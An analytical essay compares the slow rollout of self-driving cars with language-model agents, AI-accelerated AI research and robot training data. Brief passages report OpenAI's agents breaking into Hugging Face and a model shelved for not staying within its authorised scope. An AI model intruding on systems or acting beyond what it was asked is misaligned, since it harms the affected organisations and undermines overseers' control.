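OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily even though the agents fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. In October the median researcher's agents cost about $2,400 a day at the company's public prices, up from $1,500 in September. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep the agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power.

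Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. This figure counts only code the company accepted, so it gives little indication of how often Claude's first attempt worked. Rabanser and colleagues point out that people review a coding assistant's output before it takes effect, which helps explain how such assistants spread despite their unreliability.

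AI assistants may also speed up research a great deal. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which staff used mostly as an assistant.

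In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi notes that the size of the effect surprised METR's team. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate. The estimate also relies on an index of easily verified tasks, which could exaggerate the improvement. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the improvement.

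AI sales and business use have also grown quickly. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, gives a figure more than three times as high for September 2026. In a US Census survey, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2026).

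McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The flat share suggests that many companies are paying for tools that don't yet finish enough work to affect their profits, though companies may need more time to reorganise their work around the agents.

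## Where does the comparison with language models hold, and where does it fail?

The comparison holds best for demonstrations. Karpathy says he is "very unimpressed by demos" because of a perfect ride he took in a self-driving car around 2014, and language models now produce similar demonstrations. In May 2026 Google announced that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, that Google reported only one successful run, and that it released neither the code nor the logs. Google's account may be accurate, but it doesn't show how often the agents would succeed again.

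Christiano drew a similar lesson from his lost bets. He thought the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" was much bigger than test scores suggest, and that this would apply throughout machine learning. But he didn't think other jobs would need as much reliability as driving does.

### The cost of a mistake

Christiano argued that driving depends unusually on vigilance, even for human drivers. Most minutes at the wheel are easy, and a good driver is mainly someone who doesn't fail in the rare dangerous ones. Software engineers can write tests and think over their code, so they don't have to make a long series of snap decisions with no chance to check them.

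Driving software replaces labour only when nobody has to check it, but software that writes can save labour long before then. Suppose a person takes an hour to write a report, an AI system gets it right 80% of the time, and a reader needs ten minutes to tell whether it did. Someone who uses the system and rewrites its failures spends an average of 22 minutes per report. A driver who supervises driver assistance saves no time, because checking a half-hour drive takes half an hour.

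In the interview with Patel, Karpathy replied that production software resembles driving. One mistake can leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people, and he called the possible harm "almost unbounded". He made an exception for vibe coding, in which someone describes a program and accepts whatever the model writes. Patel added that if a coding agent made one catastrophic mistake in seven years' worth of work, the mistake would come far sooner than seven years from now, because agents work constantly. A thousand agents, each working at a person's pace, would make one such mistake every two and a half days on average.

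The two men are mostly describing different software. A mistake in a bank's login system may cost a fortune, while one in a prototype wastes an afternoon. Another weakness in Christiano's argument is that people can check only what they have time to read. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reports Karpathy's warning, from October 2026, that thousands of agents working together produce more than people can review. He noted that people were still reconstructing how OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face months earlier, and that mathematicians might need a long time to get through the 722 manuscripts of AI-written mathematics. If checking the report in the example took 50 minutes instead of ten, using the system would take longer than writing the report unaided.

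### Common sense

Patel objected that models now come with the common sense that cars had to acquire. Putting AI to work in a new field, he suggested, would therefore be like taking a trained driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Waymo went from five cities to fifteen in ten months, so if fields are like cities, AI should spread through them quickly.

Karpathy doubted that models generalise so well, but he also gave a reason to expect faster progress than in driving. He said a special-purpose system may be harder to build because its abilities don't come from a more general system that developers are already scaling up.

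Jobs seem to differ from one another more than cities do. Even within OpenAI, agents did far better at some types of research task than at others. Patel himself now says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that AI systems are still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems but can't work as his video editor. General training lets a model attempt a new job without years of preparation, but the model may still do the job badly.

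This unevenness also weakens the inference from cars to office work. Christiano disputed the assumption that driving is an easy problem that AI should have solved long before engineering or science, saying that nobody knows this. Driving may only feel easy because humans evolved to perceive and react quickly, and it could be as hard for a machine as research. If so, the delay in self-driving cars is no reason to expect AI to take even longer to do research.

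### Copies without vehicles

Patel pointed out to Karpathy that another copy of a language model costs far less than another car. He added that a car's software has to react almost instantly, which limits the size of its model, and guessed that such models have tens of millions of parameters. The largest model in Waymo's 2025 scaling study had 118 million, which is close to his guess, though Waymo's cars may use a different model. A language model can run in a data centre and be thousands of times larger.

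Karpathy agreed with nearly all of this and said software is vastly easier to change than anything physical. His one reservation was that large-scale knowledge work will need a huge amount of computing, which will cause its own delays.

Computing is already expensive for heavy users. In October, the agents used by OpenAI's median researcher cost about $2,400 a day at public prices. A $150,000 taxi that lasts five years, as assumed earlier, costs $82 a day. Public prices may be well above what the computing costs OpenAI, and a data centre, unlike a taxi, can switch between jobs in minutes. Still, running a copy of a model costs money, even if making the copy is free.

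The argument that AI is cheap to copy also applies only to the later part of the delay in self-driving. Before October 2020, companies did not have a car they trusted, and more copies of its software would not have helped. Cheap copying is therefore a good reason to expect AI to spread faster than self-driving taxis once it can do a job, but not to expect it to master the job sooner.

### Learning from use

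Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow change in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. Steve Newman sets out their reasoning in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. A technology goes through four stages:

1. Invention, such as a new way to train models.
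2. Innovation, when companies build products with it.
3. Adoption, when people and firms start to use the products.
4. Diffusion, when organisations, laws and habits change to suit them.

Safety concerns slow this process most where errors are dangerous, because developers can't anticipate all the conditions in which people will use a complicated model. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool made by the hospital software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

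Newman emphasises that the early stages also depend on the later ones, since developers learn from use what to fix next. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed three hours of practice against itself to play chess better than any human ever had. Waymo's technology has been in development for about 20 years, because the company had to test each stage on real roads. Some of the problems it found there would have been hard to foresee, such as Waymo's cars honking at one another in the middle of the night when they crowded into a parking lot to wait for work. If most jobs are more like driving than chess, each improvement in AI has to wait until people have used the previous version for a while. Narayanan makes the same point in a set of slides, using self-driving to illustrate the claim that "adoption puts a speed limit on innovation".

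The length of that wait depends on how quickly mistakes show up. A program that doesn't run fails within seconds, and a developer can generate millions of such failures without any customers, whereas a bad business plan may take years to fail. Newman's point therefore applies strongly to some jobs and hardly at all to others, which may be why coding agents improved before most other agents.

Newman also gives two replies that people who expect faster change could make. AI might adapt to existing jobs, so organisations wouldn't need to reorganise around it. A few bold firms might also adopt it quickly and outcompete the rest, as Uber did when it disregarded taxi laws. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to the essay's logic, arguing that effects can arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies.

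The evidence on adoption is not entirely clear. The essay relied on an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are too old to describe current use. Karpathy's estimates from October 2026 still show a wide gap between trying AI and depending on it. He thinks about six billion people have barely used a language model, one to two billion use free tools, and some 20 million use the best public models professionally for programming and mathematics. He estimates that only about 5,000 have access to the most powerful agents.

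Slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because an attacker can use a new model without waiting for any organisation to change. Kapoor and Narayanan made this distinction in May 2026, when they said their argument about speed concerns jobs, not misuse.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI models help engineer their successors, which driverless cars have never done. Thompson, a journalist who accepts much of *AI as Normal Technology*, considers this the crucial difference. He says that cars changed the world but didn't turn themselves into something else. If AI makes AI research much faster, the years of human engineering that delayed self-driving cars could be a poor guide to AI timelines.

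METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is the best evidence of such an effect. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did earlier, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It saw no sign of serious bottlenecks ahead, though Zvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of them. According to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

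Other measures are larger but less reliable:

- Anthropic staff with access to its best internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) warned that staff surveys of this kind are hard to calibrate.
- Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies researchers became more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with him.
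- Claude "leads" more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research work, up from less than 1% in February, by the company's own account. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites this figure. He also reports that the heaviest AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from about $1,000 of agent use a day to over $7,000 in one summer, but that measures spending and not results.

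Kwa's condition about concise code may well not hold. Karpathy complained in January 2026 that models write 1,000 lines where 100 would do. If Anthropic's new code were merely twice as wordy as its old code, the eightfold rise would amount to a fourfold one. Overall, the evidence supports a roughly twofold speed-up at one company. A twelvefold rise in the pace of research looks very unlikely, because the models would then have improved much faster than they did.

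Even a doubling of the pace of research matters if it lasts. Suppose that making an AI system reliable enough for some job would have taken six years at the old pace. At twice that pace, it would take three. If the pace started at twice the old one and kept doubling every year, it would take about 1.6 years. But if two of the original six years are spent waiting to see how the system performs in use, faster research can't shorten them. Doubling the pace would then bring the total down to four years, and even infinitely fast research would still leave two.

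Patel and his critics disagree about how much of AI research can proceed without such waiting. In response to his essay, Cindy Wu objected that researchers must first define a good measure of progress, and that this is most of the work. Patel answered that they already have some, such as a model's average error on text it hasn't seen. AI can help to lower that error, but, as with Waymo's scaling curve, nobody knows how low it has to go before systems are dependable. AI may therefore speed up the fall in average error more than the arrival of dependable systems. Rabanser and colleagues' results also suggest this, since reliability scores stayed flat while accuracy rose.

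O'Reilly, the technology publisher, quotes Narayanan as saying that even recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, would not be an exception to slow diffusion. He could be right about hospitals and courts, where people and rules limit how quickly AI is adopted, but he is less convincing about AI companies, which adopt their own tools within weeks.

### The release OpenAI shelved

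In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. It did so because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). An agent with this fault might change the settings on one server when asked only to repair another.

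This is the closest parallel so far to a car that drives well but still needs a safety driver. OpenAI couldn't trust the model to do only the work it was given, though there is no sign in the account that it was too weak for that work.

The comparison is weaker for the length of the delay. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, before the end of the year, so this problem delayed it by months. Nobody outside the company knows how completely the later model avoids the fault, and OpenAI may have set a stricter standard than usual after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI also had an earlier model to sell in the meantime, whereas a robotaxi company whose only product fails its safety tests has nothing to sell.

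### Four jobs compared

Jobs for language models differ so much in how serious errors are, how easily the work can be checked, and how useful the model is under supervision that a single answer for all of them would be misleading. This table compares four jobs on these three factors.

| Job | Cost of an error nobody catches | Checking before it does harm | Use under supervision | Is the driving delay a fair guide? |
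|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting text | Usually low | Easy | Saves time now | No |
| Writing code that has automated tests | Low for a prototype, very high for critical systems | Easy for whatever the tests cover | Saves time now | Only for critical systems |
| Running computer systems unsupervised | High | Hard, since commands take effect at once | Useful, but a person has to approve each step | Yes, with a shorter delay likely |
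| Prescribing medicine | Very high | Hard, since harm may take months to appear | Useful, with a doctor's approval | Yes |

The comparison fails most clearly for drafting. The person who wanted the text usually reads it anyway, so checking it takes little extra work.

The comparison is harder to judge for **tested code**. Tests catch only the mistakes somebody thought to test for, and staged driving tests have the same weakness. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026) reports Karpathy's view that agents now make subtle conceptual errors rather than simple slips, and these are the kind of errors that tests miss. For most software, users can put up with them until someone fixes them. For software that runs payments or aircraft, a company would need evidence of a very low failure rate, and there the history of self-driving cars is relevant.

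**Unsupervised system administration** needs several nines of reliability. If an agent saves $50 of labour on each task and a serious mistake costs $100,000 (both invented figures), it must make such mistakes less than once in 2,000 tasks to save money overall. Its owners can limit the damage by keeping backups, trying changes on one machine first and restricting what the agent can touch. Like a self-driving car's restricted operating domain, these precautions should let unsupervised agents start on easy systems years before anyone trusts them with difficult ones, much as Waymo started in the suburbs of Phoenix. The delay should also be shorter than it was for cars, because a fatal crash is irreversible, while a company can restore a deleted database.

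**Prescribing** is the most like driving. A prescriber faces a long tail of patients with unusual combinations of illnesses and drugs, and a bad choice may look fine for months. By the rule Kalra and Paddock used for road deaths, it would take about 30,000 prescriptions in a row without serious harm to show with 95% confidence that an AI system seriously harms fewer than one patient in 10,000. That is feasible, unlike 275 million miles for a small test fleet, but the old evidence might not apply after a major change to the model.

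For doctors and administrators, the delay applies to having AI do the job without them. They can use AI advice now, just as drivers used driver assistance while driverless cars were late.

### How much weight does one case deserve?

One failed forecast should change people's minds only slightly. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that 80% or 50% of confident technology dates fail. A single failure raises the probability of the 80% rate from 50% to 62%, but lowers the chance that the next confident date will hold only from 35% to 32%. Brooks's tally has eighteen failures. If they were independent, they would make the 80% rate almost certain and cut that chance to 20%. But they probably were not independent, so their true effect should be much closer to that of a single failure.

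Christiano's update was similarly small. He came to trust sceptical assumptions somewhat more, but said he had made many other predictions about AI and had missed about as often in each direction. In 2023 he still put a 30% probability on transformative AI by July 2033, meaning systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of human experts. He also noted that the self-driving engineers he had consulted thought his forecast for cars was far too optimistic, while the AI researchers he most respected thought 30% was too low. Those researchers may know something, or they may share a mistaken belief, as the car executives seem to have done.

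Brooks draws a stronger lesson: the cars are one case of a general habit of expecting technology to be deployed as quickly as the hype suggests. His record on driverless taxis is mixed, so it only partly supports him. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Wiblin (2026) raises a related doubt without relying on cars. He finds the evidence that AI is accelerating less decisive than it looks, and counts the gap between AI's performance on clean and messy work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting general AI. To gauge that gap, he looks at experiments in which AI managers run a real café and shop and have to deal with staff, suppliers and paperwork.

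Unlike the self-driving timelines, recent forecasts about AI have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, expected much slower progress than occurred. AI experts also underestimated progress, though by less, and so did Todd. Company leaders were the main exception, as events they expected within six months took between six and eighteen.

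That means the actual time was one to three times the forecast. GM's forecast for its driverless taxis falls within this range, since GM allowed about two years and took about four. Musk's falls outside it, since he allowed two years and even a service limited to parts of a few cities took ten. Todd's scores deserve more weight than the self-driving forecasts in predicting what AI models will be able to do, because they concern the same technology, but less in predicting when AI will replace people at work, which is a different kind of event.

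#### Zvi's reply to Karpathy

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi disputes both the comparison and the conclusion people draw from it. He regards self-driving as an exponential trend that hasn't yet reached most people, like Covid-19 in January 2020. He thinks it makes little sense to expect the next ten years of AI to resemble the last ten when AI is already speeding up its own development. He also argues that ten years isn't long, so even if Karpathy is right that general AI is a decade away, the world still faces an enormous change soon.

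The last point is sound, and many people who cite Karpathy as a sceptic overlook it. The Covid comparison has been less accurate. Zvi noted that Waymo's weekly rides had grown from 100,000 in August 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every six months, and he cited a projection of perhaps 1.5 million by the end of 2026. The next doubling, to 500,000, took eleven months. Based on California's figures, the national total was probably no more than about 650,000 in September 2026. Waymo is still growing fast, but its growth has slowed sooner than an epidemic's usually does at that stage.

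#### Has Karpathy changed his view?

Karpathy has changed his mind about whether agents are useful. In October 2025 he told Patel that agents "just don't work" as employees and that fixing them would take about a decade. By December, according to The Decoder, he had gone from writing 80% of his code by hand to leaving 80% of it to agents, though he still advised people to watch them "like a hawk" on code that matters. Later in 2026 he sounded more trusting. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach quotes him as saying that he couldn't remember when he had last corrected the system.

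Karpathy did not withdraw the march of nines in any of these statements. In February he still said that agents need human judgement and oversight, among other things, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is unrecognizable now that AI agents actually work*. In October 2026 he said that most professionals still saw only a modest benefit, while a small group felt "the vertigo of the curve going vertical". He was wrong about how soon agents would become good enough to use under supervision, but his claim about how long it will take them to work without it remains untested.

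### Forecasts of capability and forecasts of deployment

The same distinction applies to most current AI forecasts, which predict either what a system will be able to do, usually in a laboratory, or what will happen in ordinary workplaces.

| Forecaster | Date of statement | Forecast | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zvi | November 2026 | On a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away | Capability |
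| Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best human AI researchers within months or a couple of years | Capability |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 | Capability |
| OpenAI | Repeated in 2026 | An AI system that can advance AI research by March 2028 | Capability |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | About a decade until agents can work like employees | Both |
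| Kapoor and Narayanan | April 2025, restated May 2026 | Transformative economic effects over decades, without sudden mass job losses | Deployment |

Patel now expects superintelligence much sooner than he did earlier in 2026, when he would have put it "at least the better part of a decade" away. He changed his mind largely because of AI's progress in mathematics, where a program can often check a proof. He also argues that AI research suits the models better than mathematics does, because companies want methods that work and don't much care whether anyone understands why.

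Patel's forecasts for 2030 and Kapoor and Narayanan's for the economy could both be right. Of the five links between a scaling curve and widespread use, Patel's forecasts concern growing inputs, falling error and reliable performance. Kapoor and Narayanan focus mainly on the other two, which are whether anyone can demonstrate that reliability and how fast organisations will act on it. They disagree with Patel about whether a sufficiently capable AI could speed up those last two steps by testing itself, redesigning workplaces or persuading regulators. Self-driving cars offer no evidence on that question, because their software never did any of those things.

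How much the self-driving record tells us about an AI forecast depends on what the forecast predicts. The record is weak evidence against Patel's date for an AI researcher, since a laboratory can supervise such a system and discard its failures. It would be stronger evidence against treating that date as the year in which AI starts prescribing medicine alone. A forecaster defending that second claim would have to add time for validation and adoption, and Patel's essay estimates neither.

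## What does the case imply for robots trained at scale?

Robots are more like driverless cars than language models are, because they act on physical objects and some of their mistakes can't be undone. Forecasts about them also resemble earlier ones about driverless cars. According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, think humanoid robots could perform surgery, replace factory workers or serve as butlers "within a few short years". Sergey Levine, a Berkeley roboticist who co-founded the robot-software company Physical Intelligence, gave more careful dates in Patel's 2025 interview, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) reports two more forecasts, one from investors who asked why his company builds robots with wheels and one from a reader who seems to work for the humanoid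 maker Agility Robotics.

| Speaker in 2025 | Claim | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Two-legged humanoids take over most human jobs | 2027 |
| Apparent Agility employee | A humanoid safe enough to work among people in industry | 2027 |
| Sergey Levine | A robot does one useful job for real customers | Hoped for in 2026 or 2027 |
| Sergey Levine | A robot runs a household by itself | 2030, as a median |
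| Elon Musk and Jensen Huang | Robot surgeons, factory workers and butlers | "A few short years" |

None of these deadlines has fully passed, and the last one has no date, so nobody can score it. Levine's 2030 estimate is a median, so he thinks there is an even chance it will take longer. He also set a high standard, since his robot would have to follow a single instruction covering dinner, laundry and shopping for six months or a year.

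Brooks expects the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. In his January 2026 scorecard, he predicted that the dexterity of robots in real use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. His company sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investors' money, and Levine's company has a commercial interest in the opposite view.

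The robots that are already commercially useful do much narrower jobs. Ken Goldberg, another Berkeley roboticist, co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines have sorted more than 100 million packages. Goldberg (2025) reports in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* that the machines drop a package a few times an hour and that people step in to help.

### What more data has bought

Robot developers have usually collected training data by teleoperation, in which a person repeatedly steers a robot through a task. This is slow, so several groups now begin with video that people record with head-mounted cameras while working with their hands. Software estimates the hand positions in each frame, and a model learns to predict how the hands will move. The developers then train the model on a smaller number of robot demonstrations.

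*Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of the video by comparing models trained on different amounts of it. Each model then received 50 simulated robot demonstrations of each of 50 tabletop tasks, all against a plain background. The table shows how often the models succeeded when the researchers changed the scene.

| Hours of human video | New backgrounds and table surfaces | New clutter, lighting and table height as well |
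|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 49.1% | 21.5% |
| 5,000 | 62.4% | 32.2% |
| 50,000 | 73.2% | 42.9% |

In the original plain scene, the models succeeded about 88% of the time with or without human video. The video mainly helped them cope with changes, which is what a robot needs in an unfamiliar home. The results fit a simple curve:

success rate = a + b·log₁₀(hours of video)

Each tenfold increase in video therefore adds the same number of percentage points, about eight in the hardest scenes. If this trend continued, reaching 90% would take more than 40 billion hours of video, or about five million years.

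Ma and colleagues didn't rely on adding video alone, and nobody trying to get there would. With the same 50,000 hours but other changes to the model and its training, they reached 69% in randomised scenes. Adding robot data and redesigning the model raised that to 85%. Those changes helped far more than another tenfold increase in video would have, and a forecaster who looked only at the scaling curve would have missed them.

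Other groups report similarly regular trends. *HumanScale* (2026) found that prediction error on robot recordings fell steadily as human video grew from 100 to 5,000 hours. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, a study led by Nvidia, went from 1,000 to 20,000 hours and found an almost perfect fit:

error = 0.024 − 0.003·ln(D)

They define D as hours of video, but the error would then become negative at about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for an average of squared errors. The formula makes sense if D counts thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 to 0.015 over the range they tested, and would reach zero at roughly three million hours. No real model will make perfect predictions, so the line has to flatten before it reaches zero. Ma and colleagues report that another model, Dyna-2, has already trained on a million hours, so the line may not continue much further.

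#### From lower error to finished tasks

As the error fell in Zheng and colleagues' study, their robot got better at five tasks, including sorting cards and moving liquid with a syringe. Its average completion score rose from 0.30 to 0.71. The score gives partial credit, so a robot that unscrews a bottle cap but fails to put it on the table gets 0.8. The researchers gave the robot up to 100 demonstrations of each task in the same laboratory where they tested it.

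An earlier study, *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), found a weaker link between prediction error and performance. Error often did not track how well a robot did in the real world, so the study scored more than 15,000 physical attempts instead. The two findings are compatible, since Zheng and colleagues compared only five dataset sizes within one design, but the link is still uncertain, as it is for driving models.

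The 2024 study also has the most encouraging results for unfamiliar places. Its researchers taught robots four single tasks, such as pouring water and folding a towel, using demonstrations from 32 places with a different object in each. In eight new places, with new objects, the robots succeeded 85% to 92.5% of the time. For two of the tasks, four people collected all the data in an afternoon.

The variety of the training data mattered far more than the number of demonstrations in each place. Performance stopped improving after about 50 demonstrations per place, but the shortfall from a perfect score fell as a power law in the number of places. The researchers predicted that placing a computer mouse on its pad with a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places. That is 37 times as many as they used, to cut the shortfall to about one-seventh. A larger vision component helped, but a larger component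 for choosing movements didn't.

Ma and colleagues also found that variety helps. They started with two 100-hour sets of video, one covering 62 tasks and the other 2,288, and enlarged both until they became the same 5,000-hour collection. The narrower set produced a steeper curve, which they present as a reason to scale variety along with hours. Both curves end at the same point, so the steeper one mostly reflects a worse start. The advice is still sound, because the model learned more from 100 varied hours than from 100 narrow ones.

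Robots succeed much less often on tasks they weren't trained on. On 20 such real-world tasks, Ma and colleagues' robot succeeded 20% of the time after training on 14,600 hours of robot data. Adding 45,900 hours of human video, more than three times the original amount of data, raised that to 30.5%, which reduced failures by only 13%.

Results also depend heavily on who designs the test. One of Ma and colleagues' models scored 92% on one simulated benchmark and 14% on another. In *Motus2* (2026), a new model for robot hands succeeded in 84% of attempts at five tasks, such as screwing in a light bulb, while Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model failed every time. Motus2's developers chose and ran that test, so it is weak evidence of how π0.5 would do at the work Physical Intelligence designed it for. Levine says his company's robots can fold laundry and try to clean the kitchen in an unfamiliar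 home, which he calls "the very, very early beginning".

### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg's estimate starts from the text and images used to train a large vision-language model, which would take a person about 100,000 years to read and view. The largest robot dataset reported by August 2025 held about one year of recordings, and a team had collected it in under a year. At that rate, he writes, a robot dataset as large as the vision-language model's would take 100,000 years to collect.

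He meant this as a challenge to close the gap, not as a forecast. Reaching the target would take 100,000 years if collection never sped up, but about 17 years if the total doubled every year.

The target may also be far too high. Waymo's 2025 scaling study used 447,000 hours of driving, or about 51 years. The company didn't need 100,000 years of driving data to launch a taxi service, although driving is only one skill and its cars also rely on maps, simulation and a good deal of conventional engineering. A robot model can also start from a vision-language model that can already recognize a cup.

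Goldberg considers three ways to close the gap besides teleoperation.

Simulation works well for robots that walk or fly, but he calls it "notoriously unreliable" for handling objects. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water, and friction depends on surface details too small to measure. Ma and colleagues' curves should therefore be treated with caution, because they come from a simulator. Their physical tests do point in the same direction as the curves. When they changed the tablecloth and the lighting, a robot trained on human video succeeded at four tasks 67.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for one trained without it.

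Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of **human video**, but he thought estimates of hand movements from it were too imprecise for robots to learn from. The 2026 results suggest he was too pessimistic. About four-fifths of the video Ma and colleagues used came from the internet, and their software had to estimate the hand positions. They threw out more than half of what they gathered, but the rest still helped. *HumanScale* found that human video can be a better starting point than the same number of hours of robot data. If an hour of human video counts as much as an hour of robot data, Dyna-2's million hours come to 114 years, and the gap shrinks from a factor of 100,000 to about 900.

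It doesn't fully count, because these models still need robot data to work well, though they may not need much. Zheng and colleagues adapted their model to a robot's body using four hours of robot recordings and 50 hours of people doing matching tasks. The model could then learn to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, with an average score of 0.88.

Goldberg prefers to get data from working robots. He argues that companies should use conventional engineering to make robots useful now, then learn from the data they record. Ambi's machines collected 22 years of data in four years, and ten thousand robots working around the clock would gather 100,000 years of data in ten years. But if they all sorted packages, most of the data would be about packages, and the scaling studies suggest that adding more data of the same kind helps little. Goldberg has a stake in this strategy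 because Ambi follows it, although Waymo follows it too.

### Touch and falling

Brooks thinks most of this data is the wrong kind. He argues that learning from raw data worked for speech and images because engineers already knew how to record, store and transmit what people hear and see. Nobody can do that for touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip, and video doesn't record the signals they produce.

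Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. This shows how much people rely on touch, but it doesn't prove that a machine must. The woman had learned to handle matches with feeling in her fingers, and she still lit the match without it. A reader of Brooks's essay similarly objected that software can learn a task from different inputs. Brooks answered that he was arguing only against relying on ordinary cameras alone, as Tesla and the humanoid company Figure had said they would.

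The 2026 experiments partly support Brooks. When Ma and colleagues trained a model on video alone, without estimates of hand movement, it succeeded in only 13% of scenes with new backgrounds. Adding the estimates for half the video raised this to 35%. Zheng and colleagues found that recording the wrist but not the fingers gave poor results on every task. So what the data records matters a great deal, as Brooks says. But Zheng and colleagues' robot handled cards, tongs and syringes using cameras and its own joint positions, with no touch data from the human videos, so a robot can do more with vision than his essay implies. Vision hasn't yet enabled a robot to find a particular object in a bag by feel, one of Brooks's examples of ordinary human dexterity.

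His second objection concerns legs. Current humanoids balance by using powerful motors to correct every wobble. If a robot falls anyway, its stiff metal legs may already be moving fast and can hit anyone nearby. Full-size humanoids are more dangerous than small ones, which seem harmless. Brooks points out that a robot twice as tall has eight times the mass, so it needs about eight times the energy to balance. That figure is too low for the fall itself, which releases 16 times the energy because the robot's weight also drops twice as far. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot.

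More training data can't change these energies, though it may make falls rarer. The apparent Agility employee replied that companies can separate robots from their human co-workers, as factories already do with other machines, and that engineers were extending the safety standards to humanoids. A separate work area limits where a robot operates, much as an operating domain does for a self-driving car, and it lets a company start early. It also removes much of the reason for building a humanoid, which is to work in places designed for people without rearranging those places.

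### Mistakes a robot can correct

Patel asked Levine why robots wouldn't repeat the history of self-driving cars, in which impressive demonstrations were followed by a decade of waiting. Levine first answered that 2025 is a better year to start than 2009, when Google began its project. Perception software was poor then, and no car could have worked out what a "slippery floor" sign implies. He added that this doesn't make robotics easier than driving, and that handling objects is in some ways much harder.

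His second answer was that robots can learn from their mistakes on the job. Parents wouldn't let a child learn to drive alone, but they might let one wash the dishes. A car that makes a serious mistake at speed usually can't try again, but a robot that folds a shirt badly can see the problem, learn from it, and still finish the task.

The arithmetic supports his argument. Suppose a robot succeeds on 90% of attempts, always notices when it has failed, and can safely try again. If each attempt is independent, every retry cuts the failure rate tenfold without any new training, so the robot succeeds 99% of the time within two attempts and 99.9% within three.

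But a robot's attempts may be no more independent than a language model's. If a robot can never do 5% of chores, retrying won't raise its success rate above 95%. A robot also has to notice that it failed, and it can't undo some failures, such as breaking a glass, ruining a jumper or leaving a pan on the heat. Levine accepts that some tasks are safety-critical, and he hopes common sense will let a robot doing them foresee a mistake it has never made.

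He also expects people to help robots learn. While developing π0.5, his company's team found that once the model was competent enough, they could improve it by standing beside the robot and telling it what to do next, without steering its arms. Someone at home could do the same while cooking. This supervision takes much less effort than watching a self-driving car, where the driver might have to take over within a second.

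### Cars and household robots compared

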